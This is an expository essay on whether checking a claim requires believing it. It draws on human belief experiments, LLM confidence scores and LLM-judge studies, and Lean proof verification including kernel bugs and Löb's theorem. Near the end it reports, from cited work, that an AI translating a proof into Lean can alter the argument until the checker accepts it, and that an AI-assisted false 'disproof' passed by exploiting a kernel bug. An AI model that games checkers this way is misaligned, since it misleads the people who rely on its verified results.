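Misremembering a claim's label is a weak sign of accepting the claim. Using the claim as a premise is a stronger sign, and *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) looked for this in people's decisions. Participants read two crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and less serious in the other. Digits crawled past as the participants read, and some participants had to watch for the number 5. Afterwards, everyone recommended a prison sentence.

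*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) reports that participants who could ignore the digits recommended sentences of 7.03 years when the falsehoods made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Participants who were searching for a 5 recommended 5.83 years when the falsehoods excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it sound worse. These distracted participants also rated the criminal whose report contained the damaging falsehoods as more dangerous and less likeable. In a further experiment, with a college student instead of a criminal, time pressure had a similar effect on how much participants liked the student.

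This is the best evidence for the theory. The participants could see which statements were false, and the distracted ones drew conclusions from them anyway. However, the material suits the theory, because the participants knew nothing about these criminals that could have contradicted the red sentences.

Peters raises a more general problem. Gilbert assumes that distraction interrupts the mind's processing and reveals the result of an earlier stage. But perhaps the mind stays neutral about a claim while it has resources to spare, and starts to accept claims only when it runs short of them. Both accounts predict the sentencing results. They differ over what happens when people are not under strain, so a study that counts errors only from distracted people can't show which account is right. Peters argues that speed-reading studies can't either, because time pressure is also a strain. The objection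 doesn't affect the practical finding that distracted people treat some claims labelled false as true.

Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for brain activity linked to the extra step of suppressing belief. They scanned 70 people playing a version of the shell game, and led them to believe, to want, or merely to think about a hidden object being in a certain place, such as a dog in the upper right corner. The right inferior frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain, was more active when people thought about a possibility without believing it, whether or not they stood to gain from it. If understanding came with belief by default, suppressing the belief would take extra work, and the researchers suggest that the activity reflects this inhibition.

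The finding supports the theory because, on Descartes's account, a mere thought should take less processing than a belief. But it doesn't show that participants believed the thought first. People may need effort to keep an imagined location separate from what they actually believe about the dog, even if they never accepted the imagined location. Brain scans of this kind also track blood flow, which changes over seconds, so they are poorly suited to showing which of two rapid mental steps came first.

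### Checking a claim after accepting it

Even if Gilbert and Mandelbaum are right about how people understand claims, people may still be able to check a claim fairly. On this theory, they can assess a claim after accepting it and then withdraw their acceptance. Gilbert and colleagues state that the two systems reach identical conclusions if nothing disturbs them. A mathematician who supposes that $\sqrt{2}$ is a fraction for a proof by contradiction would briefly believe it, but the proof would still be valid.

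The trouble comes when something cuts the check short. Suppose that a checker completes a share $c$ of its assessments and always gets those right. If it accepts claims by default, then

$$P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{false}) = 1 - c, \qquad P(\text{rejects} \mid \text{true}) = 0$$

With 100 claims, half of them false, and $c = 0.8$, this checker accepts 10 falsehoods and rejects no truths. A checker that starts out neutral would leave 20 claims undecided, 10 of them true and 10 false. If it had to decide those by tossing a coin, it would accept about 5 falsehoods and reject about 5 truths. Mistakes under pressure therefore support the theory only if they lean towards "true".

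The same tendency to believe could affect which evidence people look for. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people asked to find out whether a woman is an extrovert tend to ask questions that would confirm it. This makes sense if considering the idea has already made them half believe it. In the studies they cite, the most effective remedy was to have people consider the opposite. On the Spinozan account, this works because people then accept the opposite too, and the two biases counteract each other.

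The theory poses a problem for Friedman's norm against investigating a question while believing an answer to it. If understanding an answer means believing it, everyone who inquires breaks the norm at the start. Friedman could still apply the norm later, once the person has had a chance to withdraw the belief, as she already asks people to do when they double-check.

### Two predictions for language models

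A language model can take in a claim from its prompt or from its training data, and the theory yields a prediction for each.

If understanding a claim already means accepting it, a model that reads a false claim in a prompt should by default use it in later answers, even if the prompt marks it as false. The model should make this error more often than it treats true claims as false. The bias should grow when the model has less opportunity to assess what it reads, for instance when it has to answer in one word instead of writing out its reasoning first. A truth probe on the model's internal activations should score a newly read falsehood as true at first and move towards "false" only later.

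Another test is to vary whether the warning comes before or after the claim. A label that follows a claim can't change the activations the model has already computed for it, since later tokens don't affect earlier ones. The model has to combine the two afterwards, much as Gilbert's librarians have to go back and add a tag. A label that comes before the claim can affect how the model processes every word of it. If models resemble the students in the smile study, the early warning should help no more than the late one. If it helps much more, acceptance is at most a default that the prompt can change.

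If the theory holds for claims learned in training, a model will come to accept a claim from documents that state it, even if those documents also say that it is false. There is some reason to expect this, because a model trained to predict text adjusts its weights to make that text more probable, whether or not the text is true. The model can still learn from the surrounding words that a claim is false, but it has to learn that connection as well as the claim. A fair test would train a model on invented claims, half of them labelled true and half false, and compare how well it learns each kind of label. If the theory is right, the model will lose the "false" labels more often. The gap should be widest early in training, since stopping early is the nearest equivalent to the interrupting tone.

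The experiments on people suggest that tests of a model should include claims that contradict what it learned in training. If the model rejects those claims and accepts only the invented ones, it resembles the people Vorms and colleagues tested, who believed plausible falsehoods and doubted claims that sounded implausible, even true ones.

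## The view that a verdict is only the evaluator's own belief

A language model with no search tool or documents has to judge a claim from what it learned in training, so asking it "is this true?" seems to be just a way of finding out what it believes. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) define a model as believing X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?" They admit that this definition is simple, and that a stricter one could also require the model to say yes to paraphrases and implications of X.

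On this view, an evaluator can read a claim without accepting it, as Descartes thought people could, and commits to its truth or falsity only when giving a verdict. Moore's observation about assertion supports this, since "It's true that the side gate is closed, but I don't believe it" sounds as odd as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe it."

On a mild reading of the view, a verdict expresses whatever the evaluator believes by the end of the check. On a bolder reading, the check only reveals a belief the evaluator had all along, so a model can't reliably judge an answer unless it already knows the right one.

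### Reading a belief from one letter

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, built a measure of confidence on this idea and called it P(True). It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and record its answer.
2. Write a new prompt containing the question and the recorded answer, and ask whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
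3. Read off the probability that the model would continue with "(A)".

The result resembles the strength of belief that Hofweber and colleagues calculate, with only one way of assenting and one way of dissenting.

Such a number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The largest model in the study, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when it judged human-written answers, except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, its scores clustered around 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Examples improved the calibration, and answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall.

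One result doesn't fit the bolder reading. On questions with short answers, the model judged answers more accurately if it first saw five of its own attempts at the question. For instance, the prompt might list James Monroe, Jefferson (twice), Adams and Washington, then ask whether Monroe was the third president. These attempts gave the model no outside information, so if P(True) simply revealed a settled belief about Monroe, the list should have made no difference.

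### Confidence scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use P(True). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computes it in much the same way, alongside two alternatives: asking the model for a score from 0 to 100, and self-consistency, which measures how often the model repeats an answer over several attempts.

Asking for a confidence score now works well for some models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and the chance of being right had an average correlation of 0.94 for five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and 0.48 for the other models. Models still tended to be overconfident on some tasks, including the checking task of spotting made-up content in other models' answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

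Confidence can also be far too high and still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle.

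If all of these scores revealed the same belief, it shouldn't matter much which one a researcher used. But *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that the self-evaluation method that best ranked answers on a given dataset was never the same for GPT-4.1 and a model with 3 billion parameters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated score as one noisy observation. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates belief by checking whether a model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. Both precautions are sensible and count against defining belief by a single yes-or-no answer.

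The scores also depend on how the answers are marked as correct or incorrect. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared the confidence that models stated with adjusted versions of it. The adjusted versions looked better when a program marked the answers by exact wording, and worse when people marked them. The program had rejected 42% of the correct answers, which made low confidence seem justified.

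### Grading without an answer key

An LLM judge often has to grade an answer without a correct one to compare it with. On the bolder reading, it should grade well only answers to questions it can answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 questions written by financial professionals and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all of them, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

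| Judge, with no reference answer | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The researchers also gave each judge its own answer to use as a reference. All five then did better on the questions they had answered correctly, and none did better on the others. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts rose to 0.86 on the first group and fell to 0.16 on the second.

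This is the best evidence for the view. GPT-4o reached 0.83 on the questions it got wrong once it had an expert's answer to compare with, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder to grade. (Lee, Hwang and Kang (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges often disregard a reference answer that contradicts what they know.) The judges in the study all date from 2024, and newer ones can answer more questions. That would make them better judges overall without removing the link between answering and grading.

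Still, most of the judges did somewhat better than chance on questions they had got wrong, so they could sometimes recognise a correct answer they had failed to produce. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found in three languages that judges tend to accept wrong answers when they don't know the right one. This resembles the default towards "true" that Gilbert described, but the reason could equally be that wrong answers often look plausible.

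Some verdicts shouldn't express the judge's belief about the world. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. No belief about building costs could have exposed the error, because the reply was about what the passages contained.

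Kumar and colleagues also measured how well three judges could tell whether claims fitted their sources. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Feng and colleagues built a grader that uses the judge's own knowledge only when an answer matches no reference and the retrieved facts don't settle the question. It made fewer errors than judges that saw only the references.

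Even so, a model's own beliefs can influence its verdict on a question about someone else. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and models sentences in which a speaker calls something "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how sure the speaker was. Seven of the ten models interpreted such words much as people do. But the models' answers also depended on whether the statement was true, much more than people's answers did.

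### How evidence changes a verdict

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how an evaluator can reach a verdict without having believed the claim. Suppose an art expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a painting is genuine. A laboratory looks for a certain pigment, which is present in 80% of genuine paintings and 20% of copies, and finds it. Writing $H$ for "the painting is genuine" and $E$ for the laboratory's finding, the new probability is

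$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

Out of 100 such paintings, 10 are genuine and 90 are copies. The pigment is in 8 of the genuine paintings and 18 of the copies, so 8 of the 26 paintings with the pigment are genuine, or about 31%. A second, independent test of the same strength would raise the probability to 64%, and a third to 88%.

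The expert ends up fairly confident in a claim that at first seemed unlikely. The calculation needs a starting probability and two conditional beliefs, about how often genuine paintings and copies contain the pigment. The expert can hold both conditional beliefs while thinking the painting is a fake, just as Frege's juror could be certain of a conditional without knowing where the accused was. A defender of the mild reading can correctly reply that the final 88% is still the expert's belief, but the expert arrived at that belief through the check.

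*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this method with a language model. The model rates from 0 to 10 how typical each new piece of evidence would look if the claim were true, and then how typical it would look if the claim were false. A program applies Bayes' rule to the ratings. To keep the model's current opinion of the claim from influencing the ratings, the researchers remove the current probability from the summary of earlier evidence in the prompt.

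Left to themselves, models follow Bayes' rule only in part. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions along with evidence of varying quality, and asked for an answer and a confidence score. On science questions, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Evidence in the prompt | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct | 0.986 | 0.915 |
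| About half of the correct evidence | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| Correct, plus some sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Conflicting with the correct evidence | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| About a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, so the model's answers didn't simply repeat what it already believed. But evidence about a different question, which should have left its confidence unchanged, lowered it more than conflicting evidence did. GPT-3.5 did worse on mathematical word problems, where conflicting evidence raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

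These figures don't cleanly test Bayes' theorem, because each score refers to whatever answer the model gave after reading the evidence. A model could switch to a wrong answer and still report high confidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking the probabilities that models assign to fixed propositions. Among models trained only to predict text, the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

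A verdict can even contradict a model's belief about a claim while being derived from the model's other beliefs. Kassner and colleagues asked a model whether heating ice will leave a puddle, and it said no. When asked about related statements, it agreed that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle. A separate program looked for the smallest change that would make all the answers consistent, giving more weight to those the model was surer of, and changed the first answer to yes. Across three sets of questions, this method made the answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without lowering accuracy.

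### Checking an answer one could not have found

Someone who has never thought about the number 8,051 has no opinion about its factors. Finding them by trying one prime after another takes 23 attempts, unless the person spots that 8,051 is $90^2 - 7^2$. But if someone else proposes 83 and 97, the check takes one line:

$$83 \times 97 = 83 \times 100 - 83 \times 3 = 8{,}300 - 249 = 8{,}051$$

The checker didn't know the factors beforehand and didn't need to believe the proposal while multiplying. A defender of the bolder reading could reply that the checker believed it implicitly, because it follows from arithmetic the checker already accepted. But then anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic already believes every correct multiplication, including ones they would get wrong if asked, and belief in that sense can't explain why people need to check.

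Kadavath and colleagues found some sign of this advantage in language models. Answers that a model scored above 0.5 were more accurate than its answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. They suggest that models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them.

How much easier checking is depends on the question, which helps explain why judges did so badly on the finance questions they couldn't answer. In one of these, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end, and has to report the cost for the first nine months. The correct answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for nine months. Any judge that can do arithmetic can check this calculation, but to know that it is the right one, the judge also has to know that accounting rules allow this simple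 treatment for low-value items. A model that knew this could probably have answered the question itself.

The bolder reading is therefore wrong, but a judge with no outside help does depend on its own beliefs. In these examples it needs beliefs about multiplication or accounting rules, which it can hold without a prior opinion on the answer it is grading.

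## The view that checking needs no belief at all

People who hold that checking needs no belief take programs that check formal proofs as their model. Such a program needs no knowledge of the proof's subject, unlike a judge that grades finance questions and must know some accounting, because it only applies fixed rules to symbols and returns "pass" or "fail". It does not believe the theorem before or after the check. Human checkers usually have beliefs about what they check, but on this view those beliefs are not essential to the checking.

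Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked, nearly always by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. People write proofs in its language, or have an AI system write them, and can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Most of this software could contain mistakes without letting a bad proof through, because a small program called the kernel rechecks every finished proof.

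### A small proof, step by step

In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lecture notes from a VIASM (2026) course in Hanoi use this to prove modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". With a new name for the theorem, the proof is:

```
theorem use_rule {P Q : Prop} : (P → Q) → P → Q :=
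  fun f p => f p
```

The first line states the theorem. The second line proves it by taking a proof `f` of "if P then Q" and a proof `p` of P, and applying `f` to `p`. Lean fills in some details that the author left out and passes the result to the kernel. In slightly simplified form, the kernel then does the following:

1. It reads `fun f p` and records that `f` has the type P → Q and `p` has the type P.
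2. It reaches `f p` and looks up `f`, which takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q.
3. It looks up `p` and finds a proof of P, which is what `f` takes. So `f p` has the type Q.
4. It puts together the type of the whole second line, which is (P → Q) → P → Q.
5. It compares this with the first line. The two match, so the proof passes.

If the second line ended in `p` instead of `f p`, step 4 would give (P → Q) → P → P, and the proof would fail. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean. P could be "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres in Paris" and Q "Britain won an extra gold medal", and the kernel would go through the same five steps without any information about the race.

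### Following a rule without endorsing it

Step 3 uses a rule: a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together make a proof of Q. It is tempting to think that anyone who reasons in this way must first accept the rule. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed where that leads in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise brings up an argument from Euclid and has Achilles write it in a notebook:

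- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further claim, C, that if A and B are true then Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z is true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and the list of premises keeps growing without anyone drawing the conclusion.

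If following a rule required first endorsing it as a further premise, no inference could ever start. In the small Lean proof, for example, the theorem `use_rule` states the rule, and once it has passed, an author can write `use_rule f p` instead of `f p`. But to check the new line, the kernel has to apply `use_rule` to `f` and then to `p`, which uses the same rule again, so at some point the kernel has to follow the rule without first endorsing it as a premise.

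Carroll's story leaves open whether a reasoner can also endorse its rules, and philosophers disagree about how much endorsement human reasoning involves. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, compare several accounts. For Paul Boghossian, people infer a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, a basic inference needs only a rule built into the mind, and the thinker doesn't have to take any stand on that rule. (This is the same Mandelbaum who thinks that people believe every claim they understand, so for him belief in claims is automatic and belief in rules is optional.)

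A built-in rule can also be bad. Gottlieb and colleagues give the example of inferring F from G and "if F then G". This rule would lead from "the ground is wet" and "if it rained, the ground is wet" to "it rained", even if a sprinkler wet the ground. A checker would apply this rule as reliably as it would a good one. Its designers have to judge whether its rules are good, because following them doesn't show that they are.

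### The computer check of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. In ordinary notation, it states that for every complex number $s$ other than 1,

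$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2, -4, -6, \dots, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, on four grounds:

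1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. Two independent tools had compared the theorem that the library proves with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
4. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had passed the exported proof.

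*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 separate files and an exported proof of about 62 gigabytes, which relies on only three standard axioms. The first day's logs show that an independent checker called nanoda passed the proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, passed its about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker returned neither "pass" nor "fail" because they didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses.

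Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. The communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas, so they certified it before most mathematicians had a chance to understand it. This strongly supports the no-belief view. The checkers also ran the same way whether or not their users expected the hypothesis to be true. But the checkers only returned results such as "accepts". The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, which required them to accept more than the checkers' output.

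### What people still have to accept

To conclude from the checker's "pass" that the Riemann hypothesis is true, a person has to accept that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and that the checker passes only valid proofs.

It is easy to make a mistake in a formal statement. The blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can compile without a proof. A false statement has no valid proof, but if a mistake made a hard theorem too easy, a proof of the wrong statement could pass. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish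 that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and rests on well-vetted definitions. Xena in effect contrasts it with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Axiom's proof was itself by far the best evidence that the statement was right. There was a plainer mismatch in some of the Lean code that OpenAI released for about 290 new theorems in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem,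 though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

A pass also applies only to the formal proof, not to a written proof that an AI system translated into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the system can change the argument during translation until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. When this happens, the formal theorem can still be correct, but its Lean proof is no evidence that the written argument works.

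Checkers can have bugs too. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean's kernel accepted. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, a bug that could have been used to prove any falsehood. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, another Lean checker, which had an unrelated bug.

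Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) treats this as discouraging, because its author knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a system's own kernel had missed. De Moura stresses that the false proof needed two different bugs, and nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. This seems a good reason to keep using several checkers, if they are up to date. But people still have to weigh agreement between checkers as evidence of soundness, and AI systems have become good at finding such bugs.

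Lean's developers responded by proving theorems about the checkers themselves. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he came to create con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The proof matches everything con-leche accepts with objects in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the set theory is free of contradictions, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors.

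This set theory is stronger than the standard kind. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refines this known equivalence. Most mathematicians are comfortable with the assumption, but one might hope that Lean could do without it by proving its own soundness.

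### Why a system can't vouch for its own verdicts

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, in "Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin", rules this out. It applies to any formal system that can do a reasonable amount of arithmetic, including Lean's logic. Such a system can encode statements and proofs as numbers, so it can express claims about what it proves. Write $\Box p$ for "the system proves $p$". Then $\Box p \rightarrow p$ means that if the system proves $p$, then $p$ is true, which amounts to vouching for the system's verdict on $p$. Löb's theorem states that if the system proves $\Box p \rightarrow p$, it already proves $p$.

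The argument uses three facts about these systems. First, if a system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable, since checking a proof is only a calculation. Second, it can prove that the first fact always holds, so it proves $\Box q \rightarrow \Box\Box q$ for every $q$. Third, it can prove that its theorems obey modus ponens, meaning that if $q \rightarrow r$ and $q$ are both provable, so is $r$.

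1. Suppose that the system proves $\Box p \rightarrow p$.
2. Construct a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $p$". The system then proves that $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow p$. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves guarantees that there is such an $L$.
3. Suppose, inside the system, that $L$ is provable. Then $\Box L \rightarrow p$ is provable too, since it follows from $L$. And $\Box L$ is provable, by the second fact. So $p$ is provable, by modus ponens. This reasoning establishes $\Box L \rightarrow \Box p$.
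4. Combining that with step 1 gives $\Box L \rightarrow p$.
5. But $\Box L \rightarrow p$ is equivalent to $L$, so the system has now proved $L$.
6. Since it has proved $L$, it can also prove $\Box L$.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give $p$.

For example, nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025. If someone had proved in Lean that "if Lean's logic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the Riemann hypothesis is true", these steps would have turned that result into a proof of the hypothesis itself.

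If $p$ is a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, then $\Box p \rightarrow p$ means that the system doesn't prove $0 = 1$, and so is consistent. A consistent system can't prove $0 = 1$, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency either. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The soundness proof for a checker that accepts everything Lean's logic can prove therefore needs an outside assumption, such as the consistency of set theory.

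A consistent system can still check proofs. Given a proof of $p$, it can follow the steps to $p$ without first proving that its verdicts are reliable. But it can't prove in advance that its verdict on $p$ would be correct unless it can already prove $p$. Löb's theorem therefore supports the same conclusion as Carroll's story, that checking can't depend on endorsing the checker first.

This limit matters more for a system that has to decide whether to trust another system like itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an AI system that takes an action only after proving it safe, and that builds a successor that works the same way. It can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it tries to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules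 this out, except for actions the first AI can already prove safe. The first AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor's own successor would need a still weaker one, and so on.

One way around the problem is to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, roughly trusts its own later estimates. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, it assigns about 90% or more now. Language models that grade answers don't reason within a fixed, consistent formal system, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit what they can conclude about their own reliability.

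### Critics who doubt that language models have beliefs

Language models check claims every day, so if they have no beliefs, checking without belief is already common outside mathematics. Bender and colleagues (2021), who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for these models, and Shanahan (2022) doubt that the models have beliefs, stressing that they are trained to predict which words come next. On this view, learning that "Lyles" is likely to follow "the winner of the 100 metres in Paris was" is different from believing that Lyles won.

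In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that sceptical arguments about belief in language models rest on a philosophical mistake. They argue, there and in a later paper on standards for belief, that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal, so whether a particular model has beliefs is largely an empirical question. The 2023 paper begins with a parable by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an angel is unimpressed by human chemists because they only relate the physical world to "internal thought-forms in a mechanical way". If the sceptical argument about models also applied to the chemists, it would prove too much. But Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim to have found beliefs in models, and the truth probes they tested in 2023 failed in basic ways.

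Stoljar and Zhang (2024) offer a different sceptical argument, that language models don't think at all. They hold that if models did think, they would be rational. But they also hold that a model's premises would be about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world, so a thinking model would not be rational. Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that a thinking model would have to be rational, since a maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if models think, they do so only by association, as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, without inferring one claim from another.

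Even if the sceptics are right that language models have no beliefs, these models don't check claims the way Lean does. GPT-4o graded finance answers much better when it could answer the questions itself, so its verdicts depended on what it had learned about finance. Anyone who doesn't call that a belief still has to explain the dependence. Lean's kernel doesn't rely on learned knowledge of a proof's subject, and this matters more for the reliability of its verdicts than whether either system has a mind.

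### A language model inside a logic that tolerates contradictions

Some systems combine the two kinds of checking. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) let a language model judge simple claims and a formal reasoner draw conclusions from its judgments. Models contradict themselves, which is a problem because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a model accepts both "this drug is safe" and "this drug is not safe". The first implies that either the drug is safe or Paris is in Spain. The second rules out the drug being safe, so it follows that Paris is in Spain.

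Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, one in which a contradiction doesn't make everything provable. When the reasoner needs to know whether a simple claim is true, the system asks the model two separate questions: can it verify the claim, and can it refute it? The main combinations are these:

| Model can verify the claim | Model can refute the claim | What the reasoner records |
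|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Evidence for the claim only |
| No | Yes | Evidence against the claim only |
| Yes | Yes | A contradiction |
| No | No | Not enough knowledge |

A third value for either question covers cases where the model gives no usable reply. The system sends the model each question several times and stores the majority answer, so that the claim keeps the same value throughout the reasoning.

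In one example, the claim is that America was discovered in 1492. The model can neither verify the claim, because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers were there earlier, nor refute it, because the date is right from a European perspective. Asking only "is this true?" would have forced an answer and hidden the difficulty. Frege held that answering "no" was just judging the opposite thought true. Allen and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Ian Rumfitt in treating assertion and denial as separate acts, so failing to verify a claim doesn't count as refuting it.

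On two sets of factual claims, asking the model both questions instead of one raised its macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to each class of answer, by about 6 percentage points. One drawback was that the system gave no verdict on claims where the model was inconsistent or uncertain, so it covered fewer claims.

The researchers also tried the reasoner on a set of 228 statements about medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions that pointed to medically significant errors, such as inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. In ordinary logic, any one of these contradictions would prove every other statement in the set, but here they did not affect unrelated statements.

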